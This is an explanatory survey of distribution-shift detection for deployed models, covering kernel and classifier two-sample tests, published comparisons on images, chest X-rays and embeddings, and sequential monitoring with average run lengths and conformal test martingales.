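Any split-sample test can give different answers for different random splits. Hu and Lin found that combining the p-values from several splits raised the power, with little further gain beyond five splits. However, *DUAL*, a 2025 paper on learning kernels, notes that several splits may be no better than one.

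### When the target batch is small

Splitting the data causes the most trouble when only a few new inputs have arrived. With 20 new X-rays, an even split leaves ten for training and ten for testing. A flexible network can separate the ten training X-rays from source images by memorising them, and will then do no better than chance on the test set. With ten source and ten target images in the test set, even a good classifier would need to label at least 15 of the 20 correctly to detect a shift.

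*Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) likewise warns that a kernel trained on too few examples will overfit. Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *LOTTERY* that more source data doesn't solve the problem, because the shortage is in the target sample. They instead learn from the source data alone and keep every target input for the test.

The method divides the source data into three parts. It uses the first to build several scores for how unusual an input is. One score measures the input's distance from the mean, adjusted for the covariance, and another its average distance to its nearest neighbours. Others compare the density of the data around the input with the density around its neighbours, or measure the input's similarity to chosen source examples. The second part supplies the mean and spread of each score, which are used to put the scores on a common scale. To compute the statistic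 for a target batch, the method averages each standardised score over the batch, squares the averages and adds them up. A permutation test then pools the target batch with the third part of the source data.

For example, if two standardised scores average 0.5 and −0.2 over the batch, the statistic is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. The false alarm rate is exact because the scores are built without the target data. As with PCA, the weakness is that the scores describe the source data, and the test will miss a shift that leaves their averages unchanged.

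Another approach, cross-fitting, uses each part of the data in turn for training and for testing. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) uses it to recover some of the power lost to splitting the data. The method is valid only if the learner is stable, meaning that small changes in the training data hardly change the result. This condition is hard to meet when a large network is trained on only a handful of images.

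### Combining many kernels without a split

If the analyst is mainly unsure which bandwidth to use, they can try several on all the data and correct for multiple testing. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) describes a test called MMDAgg that does this with a set of Gaussian kernels.

MMD-FUSE merges the results into one statistic instead. For r kernels it computes

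(1/λ) × log( (1/r) × Σ exp(λ × MMD²ₖ) )

where MMD²ₖ is the estimate from kernel k. This is a soft maximum. Suppose three kernels give 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. A very small λ returns their average, 0.05, and a very large one returns the maximum, 0.10. With λ = 50 the result is about 0.08, so the strongest kernel dominates but the others still count. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) explains the drawback of a plain maximum: it rises as the analyst adds kernels, whether or not they are relevant, and kernels with different bandwidths give values on different scales. A permutation test that recomputes the whole statistic for every shuffle allows for the number of kernels automatically.

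*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) also combines the MMD estimates of several kernels into a single statistic. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) uses all the data both to weight a fixed set of kernels and to run the test. The test remains valid because the method corrects the null distribution for the choice of weights.

*Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, October 2026) describes a test that needs neither a split nor a trained model. The test blends each source input with each target input and adds noise. If the samples come from the same distribution, a blend of three parts source to one part target has the same distribution as the reverse, so any difference between the two blends is evidence of shift. The amount of noise acts much like a bandwidth, and a single permutation test combines several amounts.

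They report that it matches or outperforms the leading kernel tests, and prove that, with suitably designed noise, its sensitivity improves with sample size at the best possible rate. The proof requires the difference between the two densities to be smooth: its smoothness, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated, must exceed three quarters of the dimension. For 32 components that means more than 24, so the theorem offers limited reassurance about images.

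All these methods choose among kernels that the analyst fixed beforehand. If none of those kernels responds to the shift, combining them will not help, but a learned kernel might. *DUAL* trains several deliberately different kernels on one part of the data and combines them on the other. Training improves the kernels but leaves a smaller sample for the test.

### When a fixed representation is better

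A detector that learns from raw inputs will use whatever separates the samples most easily, which may not be what the analyst cares about. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used two-sample tests to judge image generators. On raw pixels, every test distinguished real images from generated ones almost perfectly, however realistic the generated images looked, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern in them. The tests detected a real difference, but their results were useless for ranking the generators.

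They then passed all the images through ResNet-34, a network already trained on ordinary photographs, and ran the test on the features it extracted. They found that the results now varied between generators, and judged the rankings useful for choosing among models.

A hospital faces a similar choice. If a change in file compression affects every X-ray, a domain classifier trained on pixels may detect that change and miss a fainter one in the patients. Features from a network trained on X-rays may be largely unaffected by the compression. A fixed representation is also safer for small, frequent batches, because it needs no retraining for each batch and leaves the whole target batch for testing.

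Liu and colleagues caution that this works only if features learned for another task happen to reflect the shift, which is hard to know in advance. Using part of the sample for learning is easier to justify when the analyst has thousands of target inputs and no good idea of what might change.

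## Which detectors have done best in comparisons?

Researchers compare detectors by creating shifts of known size and counting how often each method raises an alarm. Many later studies start from a comparison by Rabanser and colleagues, in which testing the deployed classifier's soft outputs one at a time detected more shifts than any other method. Later studies of X-rays, aerial photographs and embeddings only partly support this result, and some do not measure false alarms.

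### The founding comparison

Rabanser and colleagues changed the target images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ten ways:

- random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100 (three shifts)
- rotation, sideways movement and zoom at three strengths, with rotations of 10, 40 or 90 degrees (three shifts)
- adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to mislead a classifier
- "knock-out", which removes some of the images in one class
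- knock-out combined with medium image changes
- a target sample from a single class, with medium image changes

They applied each shift at 10%, 50% and 100%. For most shifts, the percentage is the share of images altered, and for knock-out it is the share of the class removed. They ran every detector at the 5% significance level on 10 to 10,000 target images, and repeated everything on five random splits of the data. With ten shifts, two datasets, three percentages and five splits, each detector had 300 runs at each sample size. The table gives the share of runs in which each detector raised an alarm.

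| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's soft outputs, KS | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Raw pixels, KS | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Domain classifier, binomial test | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Classifier's hard outputs, chi-squared | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
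| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |
| Classifier's soft outputs, MMD | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | not run |

With 1,000 images, tests on the classifier's confidence scores (soft outputs) detected 70% of the shifts, while tests on its predicted labels alone (hard outputs) detected only 46%. The domain classifier did badly with few images because it needs half of them for training, but with 1,000 it did nearly as well as the KS test on raw pixels.

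The ranking of representations depends on the test. The soft outputs were the best representation for KS tests but the worst for MMD at 1,000 images, probably because most soft outputs are very close to 0 or 1. The KS test uses only the order of the values, so a fall in confidence from 99.99% to 99% can count as much as a fall from 90% to 10%. The smaller fall would barely affect MMD with a Gaussian kernel and the median bandwidth.

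### Which shifts stay hidden

The averages conceal large differences between shifts. The next table breaks down the results for the best representation with each kind of test.

| Shift | Soft outputs with KS, 1,000 images | Soft outputs with KS, 10,000 images | Untrained autoencoder with MMD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Medium noise | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
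| Large noise | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small image change | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Medium image change | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Large image change | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Adversarial images | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Knock-out | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Knock-out and medium image change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| One class only and medium image change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Small noise went undetected even with 10,000 images. Each figure in this table comes from 30 runs, so 0.10 means three alarms. If the runs were independent, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate and no ability to detect the noise would have about a 19% chance of raising three or more alarms in 30 runs. The result is therefore no evidence that the detector responds to small noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a person could not see noise with a standard deviation of 1 either.

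Knock-out is hard to detect for a different reason. Removing 10% of one of ten equal classes lowers that class's share of the data only from 10% to 9.1%. Stronger shifts of other kinds were also easier to detect. With 1,000 images, the soft outputs detected 40% of the small shifts, 66% of the medium ones and 96% of the large ones. They detected 54% of the shifts applied at 10% and 84% of those applied at 100%.

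The overall ranking also depends on which shifts the researchers included. At 1,000 images, the soft outputs led the autoencoder by 0.09 on average, and about half of that lead came from the adversarial images. Attackers design such images to change a classifier's outputs, so a test on those outputs has an advantage. On the three noise shifts, the autoencoder averaged 0.46 and the soft outputs averaged 0.40.

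### How far the results generalise

These experiments used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, ten classes and a ResNet-18 classifier. The shifts were artificial, except in a few additional datasets. The five splits reuse the same images, so 300 runs provide less information than 300 independent experiments. Rabanser and colleagues also ran the detectors on data without a shift, but their main results do not include a false alarm rate. Without that rate, a reader cannot rule out that some detectors scored higher partly because they raised alarms more readily.

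*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* partly checks the published results by rerunning KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and MMD. Its detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. The largest differences, about 14 points, were for random projections, and the researchers could not fully explain the one at 1,000 images. They did not rerun the tests on classifier outputs, so the finding that drew the most attention still rests on the original experiments.

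In the rerun, the methods did much worse on CIFAR-10's small photographs than on MNIST's digits. With 1,000 images, all three methods detected every combined image and class shift on MNIST, but only about 60% of them on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10's adversarial images, MMD detected 7% of the shifts and the KS tests detected none. Detection rates on digits are therefore a poor guide to how well these methods would work on X-rays or street scenes.

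### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a real shift. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and a classifier for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They compared three representations of the X-rays, using MMD with each: 512 numbers from an autoencoder already trained on chest X-rays, the classifier's 14 outputs, and both lists joined.

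For the start of the pandemic, they compared 500 images from one 30-day window with 500 from an earlier window, with a 30-day gap between the two, and moved both windows forward through time. The joint detector raised an alarm after the first wave of COVID-19 began and another around its end, both with a delay. The second alarm makes sense because the earlier window contained pandemic images by then, so a return to normal also counted as a change. Some delay is inevitable with this design because a 30-day window takes time to fill with new cases.

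Meanwhile, the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a patient with a finding higher than one without it. Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect changes in the data, but the stable AUROC also means that this alarm did not indicate a fall in AUROC.

They then simulated shifts by replacing part of a 4,000-image target sample with patients from one group. The classifier's outputs were nearly as sensitive as the joint representation, which was usually more sensitive than the autoencoder alone. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the joint detector, but it took an extra 30% of patients over 65.

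The researchers see a hint of inequity in this difference, but much of it may be due to group size. Young adults made up 6% of patients, so replacing 5% of the sample with young adults raises their share to 10.7%, an increase of more than three quarters. Patients over 65 made up 62%, and the same replacement raises their share only to 63.9%. Group size does not explain everything, however, because inpatients were easier to detect than outpatients even though inpatients were the larger group.

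Detection depended heavily on sample size. With 500 images, no simulated increase in male patients brought the p-value below 0.1. With 4,000, the p-value fell below 0.05 once the researchers had replaced 40% of the sample with men. If half of the original patients were men, that would raise their share to 70%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

Kore and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate and did not correct their p-values for the many tests they ran. The timing of the COVID-19 alarms fits the known events, but a monitor that tests repeatedly at the 5% level will also raise alarms when the data have not shifted. The study therefore shows that these detectors can respond to a real shift, but it does not show how far a hospital could trust an alarm.

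### When an embedding beats the outputs

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, found a ranking that seems to contradict the founding comparison. They applied 30 changes to chest X-rays, including blur, rotation and altered brightness, each at three severities. For each of two public classifiers, they reduced the 1,024-number embedding to 64 principal components and compared it with five of the classifier's outputs. Each MMD test used 200 reference images and 200 altered ones.

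The embedding test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. For the mildest changes, the rates were 90% and 45%. On unaltered images, each test raised one or two alarms in 30 windows for each classifier, so a difference in false alarms does not explain the gap. In repeats of the comparison with two other networks, the embedding test detected 28 and 29 of the 30 changes, while the output test detected 20 and 16.

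The conflict with Rabanser and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Their comparison included compressed pixels and final outputs but not the classifier's embedding. Their best results from outputs came from KS tests, and MMD on outputs was as weak in their experiments as it was here. Badea and colleagues' five outputs also tended to rise and fall together, with at least 90% of their variance along one direction, which gave the output test little information. All 30 changes affected the images, and none affected prevalence, the kind of shift covered by Lipton and colleagues' guarantee for classifier outputs.

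An embedding test can be less sensitive than an output test. On the two additional networks, Badea and colleagues moved the embeddings so that all five outputs rose by the same amount, without changing anything else. The output test detected all four of the larger movements, and the embedding test detected none. When they moved the embeddings in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's outputs, only the embedding test detected the change, and it did so every time.

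### Open-source tools on aerial images

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared three ready-to-use software libraries. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs, then applied them to two others with the same kinds of scene. In the harder case, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 classifier fell from 98% to 84%.

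Two of the libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, test a window of images at once. Detection generally improved as the window grew from 16 to 32 to 64 images. In the ResNet-18 experiment, Alibi-Detect's Cramér-von Mises test did well even with 16 images. This test resembles the KS test but adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions instead of using only the largest gap. NannyML's Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, rarely detected the shift in small windows. The ranking varied with the classifier and the target collection.

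The third library, PyTorch-OOD, scores each image separately. Its six methods had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. AUROC now means the probability that a shifted image is scored as more unusual than a source image. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the shifted images would also have flagged 83% to 88% of the source images.

Almansour and Tonguz conclude that window methods detect shift better, while single-image methods respond faster. The first half of this conclusion compares different tasks, since window methods judge a group of images and single-image methods judge one. A score that is unreliable for one image can detect shift very reliably when averaged over a small window. For example, if the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.77 means that the average scores of source and target images differ by about one standard deviation. Averaging the scores of 16 independent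 images cuts the standard deviation to a quarter. If the source average is known precisely, a one-sided test at the 5% level would then detect the shift more than 99% of the time.

The researchers counted the window methods' alarms only in shifted windows, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%. The results therefore cannot show which library is most accurate. The timings are more informative. The same KS test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML, so speed can depend on the software as well as the statistical test. The single-image methods took between 0.1 and 3.7 milliseconds per image, which matters on a drone with limited computing power. None of these times include waiting for a window to fill.

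### Embeddings from foundation models

Many systems now pass images or text through a large pretrained network and train only a small model on the resulting embeddings. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested 15 existing detection methods and one of their own on 14 datasets, seven of which consisted of such embeddings. The classifiers were TabPFN and TabICL, which make predictions from a table of labelled examples without being retrained for each task.

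They used batches of 128 inputs and set the threshold for a false alarm rate of 5%. They wanted detectors that raise no alarm when accuracy barely falls, so for those shifts they counted the absence of an alarm as a success. The table below instead counts every alarm as a detection. Its last column gives results for a method that uses only the classifier's highest probability for each input.

| Embedding dataset | Fall in accuracy, in points | Soft outputs | MMD | Highest probability |
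|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Reviews | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| CelebA (faces) | 4.5 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 7.4 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 8.9 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Waterbirds (birds on land and water) | 11.6 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.4 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| PACS (several artistic styles) | 27.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

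MMD detected more than the soft outputs on five datasets, the same on one and less on CIFAR-10.1. On the seven tabular datasets, MMD raised an alarm in every batch, after rounding in the published figures, while the soft outputs averaged a rate of 0.70. These results are closer to Badea and colleagues' than to those of the founding comparison. The highest probability did surprisingly well for a single number, and its average on the embedding datasets was slightly better than MMD's.

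The CIFAR-10.1 result suggests how much a good representation can help. Liu and colleagues' deep kernel detected this shift 74% of the time with about 1,000 test images from each set, while methods based on classifier outputs did better here with batches of 128. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but most of the gain probably comes from the pretrained network, since these detection methods are simpler than the deep kernel.

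### A nearest-neighbour test for text

Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, propose a nearest-neighbour test that treats the reference and target samples differently. In its simplest form, it counts only the reference points whose nearest neighbour in the pooled data is also a reference point. With n reference points, m target points and no shift, the expected count is

n(n − 1) / (n + m − 1)

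With 250 points in each sample and no shift, about 125 reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbour. If the target points have moved away, reference points mostly have each other as neighbours, and the count rises towards 250. The test raises an alarm when the count is unusually high.

On normally distributed data with 250 points per sample and up to 2,500 dimensions, MMD and a classical test of means did better than the new test when the mean changed. When the target data became more spread out, the new test had the highest power, followed by MMD. The older nearest-neighbour test, which adds up the matches in both samples, lost almost all its power, as Chen's analysis would predict.

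The same analysis suggests that a test responding only to high counts would probably miss a shift that made the target data less spread out. Many reference points would then have target points as their nearest neighbours, so the count would fall. The simulations included only targets with a wider spread.

For text, Zakharov and colleagues compared embeddings of scientific abstracts written by people with embeddings of abstracts written by GPT-4. Most of the tests rarely missed the difference at moderate sample sizes, so it is hard to rank them by power on this task. However, the false alarm rate could stray from the intended 5% when they calculated the p-value with a large-sample formula. A permutation test brought the rate back close to 5% and kept most of the power.

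They also used the count to look for hallucinations, which are claims that the source text does not support. One sample was a language model's internal representations of the words in a prompt, and the other was its representations of the words in its answer. Across three datasets and two models, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.78. It was always within 0.03 of the older nearest-neighbour test's AUROC, a difference within the reported uncertainty. Words in one answer depend on each other, so this is also quite different from testing two samples of independent inputs.

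### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison has to include batches without a shift, drawn in the same way as the shifted ones. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* added artificial drift to a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish e-commerce company. KS tests on each column, with a Bonferroni correction, raised an alarm at every position after the drift began, which would have been a perfect score if the paper had tested only drifted data. But they also raised an alarm at every position before the drift, because some columns contained identifiers that the sampling method made differ between the reference and target data even without drift.

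Measuring a false alarm rate precisely takes many unshifted batches. Badea and colleagues did more than most by testing 30 unshifted windows across the same boundary between datasets as their shifted images. But two alarms in 30 windows are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%. A study needs at least 150 independent unshifted batches to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 5%.

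Comparisons should also set every detector's threshold in the same way. In the Trendyol experiment, a fast approximation of MMD detected 80% of the strongly drifted positions and raised false alarms at 3% of the others. The researchers had set its threshold using undrifted data, some of which they reused to measure the false alarm rate. The other methods kept their default thresholds. One of them, based on the Wasserstein distance, had a false alarm rate of about 10%, so its detection rate is not directly comparable with MMD's. A new threshold would not have helped the KS tests, because their statistic had almost no correlation with the amount of drift.

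Nguyen and colleagues chose their method's learning rate separately for each dataset, using data they knew to be shifted, although a detector should not be tuned on the shift it will have to find. They acknowledge that their guarantee on false alarms does not cover this procedure, and report that a fixed learning rate gives similar average performance. Even with fixed settings, their guarantee allows a false alarm rate of about 7%, because they estimated the 5% threshold from only 50 batches.

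To find out why one detector beats another, researchers need to vary the representation and the test separately. Kore and colleagues used MMD throughout, so their results don't show how KS tests would have performed on the same outputs. Detectors also need to be compared on the same total amount of data. A method that trains on half the target batch, as the domain classifier did in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, should be counted as using the whole batch.

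Researchers should report results for each kind of shift separately, because an average depends on the mix of shifts they tested. A hospital that mainly expects new scanners can then give more weight to the results for image changes, and one that expects epidemics can look at the results for changes in disease prevalence.

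## How can data be tested continuously without constant false alarms?

A hospital that tests each day's X-rays for shift at the 5% significance level should expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05), even if the data don't shift. If the daily tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Staff who keep investigating false alarms will probably start to ignore the alarms.

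With a Bonferroni correction for the year's 365 tests, a KS test with 100 inputs in each sample would need a gap of 0.31, rather than 0.19, to raise an alarm. The hospital would also have to decide in advance how long to monitor, and after a year it would have used up its 5% allowance for false alarms.

### Average run length

Monitoring usually has no planned end, so statisticians replace the significance level with the average run length, the expected time until the first false alarm when nothing changes. For independent tests at level α, this average is 1/α tests. The daily test at 5% has an average run length of 20 days. To get one false alarm a year on average, the hospital would need to test at a level of 1/365, or 0.27%.

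Even at the 0.27% level, there is an 8% chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, warn that a detector can have a long average run length and still often raise a false alarm early. For example, a detector that raises a false alarm on the first day 30% of the time and otherwise runs for 1,000 days before raising one has an average run length of about 700 days.

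Detection delay, the time between a change and the alarm, is the counterpart of power. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens both the delay and the run length, so delays can be compared fairly only between detectors with the same average run length.

### Choosing the windows

A small window of recent data fills quickly but gives a test little power. Suppose a hospital takes 20 X-rays a day and monitors the average of one score, whose mean in the source data it knows precisely. It can test the X-rays in batches of one day, seven days or 30 days, using a one-sided test with the significance level set to give one false alarm a year on average. The table shows the average delay, in days, in detecting a change that happens just as a batch begins.

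| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Daily batches | Weekly batches | 30-day batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 7 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 33 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 37 | 35 |

Daily batches work best for detecting a large shift and worst for a small one. An analyst who doesn't know what size of shift to expect can run two or three window sizes side by side, with a stricter significance level for each.

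With a sliding window, a detector can test after every new input instead of waiting for a batch to fill. Each new input replaces the oldest one in the window. But consecutive windows share nearly all their inputs, so their test results are strongly correlated. If one window raises no alarm, the next probably won't either. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) point out in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* that a threshold chosen for the first window therefore gives a lower, unknown false alarm rate in later windows. This makes detection slower than necessary.

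They set the thresholds by simulation instead. For a window of W inputs, the steps are:

1. Draw 2W − 1 inputs at random from the reference data to act as a mock stream, and use the rest as the reference sample.
2. Slide the window along the mock stream and compute the test statistic at each of its W positions.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, say 25,000.
4. Set the first threshold so that a share α of the mock streams exceed it at the first position.
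5. Discard those streams, set the next threshold in the same way from the remaining ones, and continue to the last position. The last threshold applies from then on.

In experiments with simulated data, this method kept the average run length within about 1% of its target, while two earlier detectors typically missed theirs by 15% to 25%. Cobb and colleagues also tried it on tissue scans from several hospitals. They reduced each scan to 32 numbers with an autoencoder and tested the results with MMD in windows of 100. With a target of 5,000 scans, the average run length was 4,949. When the scans started coming from a new hospital, the alarm came after 53 scans on average, when the new scans filled about half the window.

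The analyst also has to choose between a fixed and a sliding reference sample. Suppose a score drifts upwards by 0.01 standard deviations a day. A comparison of this week with last week shows a difference of only 0.07, but after a year the score is 3.65 standard deviations from where it started. A test against a fixed sample from the source data will reveal this drift, but it will also keep raising alarms after a change that the hospital has investigated and accepted. A sliding sample eventually includes the data from after such a change, so it is better for detecting new, abrupt changes.

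### Betting against "no change"

Another approach limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Suppose an analyst receives a number p between 0 and 1 each day. If nothing has changed, p is uniformly distributed and independent of earlier values. The analyst starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and each day bets half of it, at even odds, that p will be below 0.5. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. These outcomes are equally likely if nothing has changed, so the bet is fair.

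Ville's inequality says that someone who starts with 1, makes only fair bets and never goes into debt is unlikely ever to become rich:

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

If the analyst raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Suppose the analyst stops betting once the wealth reaches 20, and let r be the probability of ever reaching it. The average final wealth is then at least 20r. Fair bets cannot raise the average above its starting value of 1, so r is at most 1/20.

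Eight wins in a row would take the wealth to 1.5⁸, or 25.6, and set off the alarm. With a less extreme change, where p falls below 0.5 on 80% of days, the wealth grows by about 20% a day and reaches 20 in about 16 days.

### Conformal test martingales

To use this method on images or text, the analyst needs a way to turn each input into a uniform p. A conformal p-value does this by ranking a score. The score might be the distance from an X-ray to the most similar training image. For the nth input, the p-value is

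p = (number of lower scores + θ × number of equal scores) / n

The counts cover all n inputs so far, including the new one, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 96 of 99 earlier X-rays score lower than the new one, the other three score higher and θ is 0.5, then p is 96.5/100, or 0.965.

If the inputs are exchangeable and the analyst fixes the score in advance, these p-values are uniform and independent for data of any dimension. The wealth from betting on these p-values is a conformal test martingale. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given its past, equals its current value.

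Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, tested this approach on wine data. They trained models on white wines, then ran the martingale on more white wines followed by red ones. Their bettor divides its wealth among three accounts, one that bets on small p-values, one that bets on large ones and one that does not bet. At each step, 1% of the wealth can be redistributed among them. With an alarm at a wealth of 100, the median delay was 29 red wines when the score was the distance to the nearest training wine, 55 when it was a neural network's prediction error, and 720 for the least effective score they tried. Of these scores, only the distance needs no labels.

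*Testing exchangeability* (2021), a paper on related tests, notes that the decision to stop must depend only on the p-values. An analyst who also looks at the raw data to choose a stopping time loses the guarantee.

### Why long quiet periods are a problem

While nothing changes, a bettor typically loses money even though the bets are fair, because a few very lucky sequences keep the average wealth at 1. In the earlier example, typical wealth falls by about 13% a day and is below one millionth after 100 days without a change. If the change comes then, wealth takes about 94 days to reach 20, instead of the 16 days it would take starting from 1.

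Vovk and colleagues therefore recommend two other procedures for later stages of monitoring. In the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, a new bettor effectively arrives at every step with a wealth of 1, and an alarm is raised when the bettors' total wealth reaches a threshold c. If nothing has changed, the total grows by 1 per step on average, so the average run length is at least c. CUSUM (cumulative sum) uses only the richest bettor's wealth. With either procedure, a false alarm may eventually become certain. In a simulation of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure with a threshold of one million, the average run length was 1.125 million steps, but a quarter of the runs ended before step 320,000.

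Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that even these procedures can be slow to detect a change. One reason is that when a bettor spreads wealth over several strategies, the most cautious strategy loses least during a quiet period and ends up with nearly all the wealth. A bettor who arrives later starts with the same division, so the strategy that would profit from the change has almost no wealth to bet. The redistribution among accounts in the wine experiment limits this problem.

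Their solution is to give each new bettor a fresh division of wealth. With suitable weights on the starting times, the same method can control either the chance of ever raising a false alarm or the average run length. They also learn the score from the data. For late changes and long run lengths, the delay is then approximately

log(average run length) / KL

where KL is the divergence of the new distribution from the old one, and they prove that no method can do better to a first approximation. For the earlier example of a 0.4 shift in one coordinate, KL is 0.08. An average run length of 10,000 inputs would therefore mean a delay of about 115 inputs. Real delays are likely to be longer, because the method first has to learn a good score.

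In one simulation, their method detected the changes that came latest about 350 times faster than a standard martingale. That figure exaggerates the usual benefit because both methods used a very aggressive bet, under which the typical wealth falls by nearly a factor of three with each quiet input. In Vovk and colleagues' simulations, wealth took nearly 600 quiet inputs to fall by a factor of ten.

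### Adapting to benign change

An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm over any lasting change, including one the model handles well. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the p-values to changes in the inputs. Suppose patients under 30 made up 10% of the source data and now make up 40%. The method multiplies the weight of the source scores by four for patients under 30 and by two thirds for older patients. If the relation between input and label is unchanged and the weights are correct, the new p-values are again uniform.

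The method runs a separate martingale on the inputs alone to decide when to start adapting. It then trains a domain classifier and derives the weights from the classifier's output. The main martingale also needs labels, because its score compares each prediction with the true outcome.

When Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients in medical spending data without making the model's prediction intervals less reliable, the standard martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the weighted martingale raised an alarm when the brightness changed severely but not when it changed slightly. Weighting slowed detection only slightly when the relation between input and label changed. On the medical data, the average delay was 116 patients with weights and 115 without.

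The guarantee on false alarms requires correct weights, but the method has to estimate them, so an alarm may mean that the estimate is poor. In a later version of the paper, the researchers also corrected their general theorem, which now requires that a new observation not depend on the order of earlier ones once their values are known. They report that the correction does not affect their experiments. When labels are scarce, an alternative is to monitor the model's error rate using a few true labels and many predicted ones, as Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) do in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*.

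### Correlated data and expected cycles

All the guarantees so far assume that the inputs are exchangeable or independent when nothing has changed. Data that arrive over time often violate both assumptions. During an outbreak, for example, today's patients resemble yesterday's. Suppose the correlation between one input's score and the next is 0.5, and halves with each further step. The variance of the average over a large window is then three times what an ordinary test assumes, and a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 26%.

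Cycles in the data can also cause unwanted alarms. If a hospital X-rays mostly emergency patients on Sundays, a sensitive test against a reference sample from the whole week will raise an alarm every Sunday. More respiratory infections in winter, or more elderly patients from a new clinic, can also trigger alarms. A better threshold will not solve this because the distributions really do differ, and making the detector less sensitive would also hide changes that matter.

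Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in randomly shuffled batches. Shuffling a week's X-rays removes the order of the days within that week, but testing has to wait until the week ends. Shuffling within weeks does not remove differences between winter and summer.

### Testing for change beyond a known context

The hospital could compare Sundays only with Sundays. This works for a few clear categories, but less well for a context that varies continuously, such as the weather or the time of day. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) presents a more general method. The analyst records a context c for each input, and the null hypothesis becomes p(x|c) = q(x|c) for every context that occurs in the target data. In the paper's example, a batch of night-time wildlife photographs that contains only wolves and owls need not indicate a shift, but an owl in a daytime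 batch would be evidence of one.

The test statistic is an average over the target contexts:

average of MMD²(p(x|c), q(x|c))

The method sets aside some of the target contexts, often a quarter. Few inputs share exactly the same context, so for each context set aside, the method computes an MMD that gives most weight to inputs with similar contexts. For example, a photograph taken at 2 a.m. counts heavily in a comparison for 3 a.m. and hardly at all in one for noon.

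An ordinary permutation test would not give a valid p-value, because shuffling would spread day and night photographs evenly across the two samples. Cobb and Van Looveren instead train a classifier to estimate, from the context alone, the probability that an input comes from the target sample, and use that probability to assign inputs to mock samples. If 80% of the pooled night photographs are from the target sample, each has an 80% chance of going into the mock target sample. The mock samples therefore keep the original imbalance between day and night, and only a difference beyond that imbalance counts as evidence of shift.

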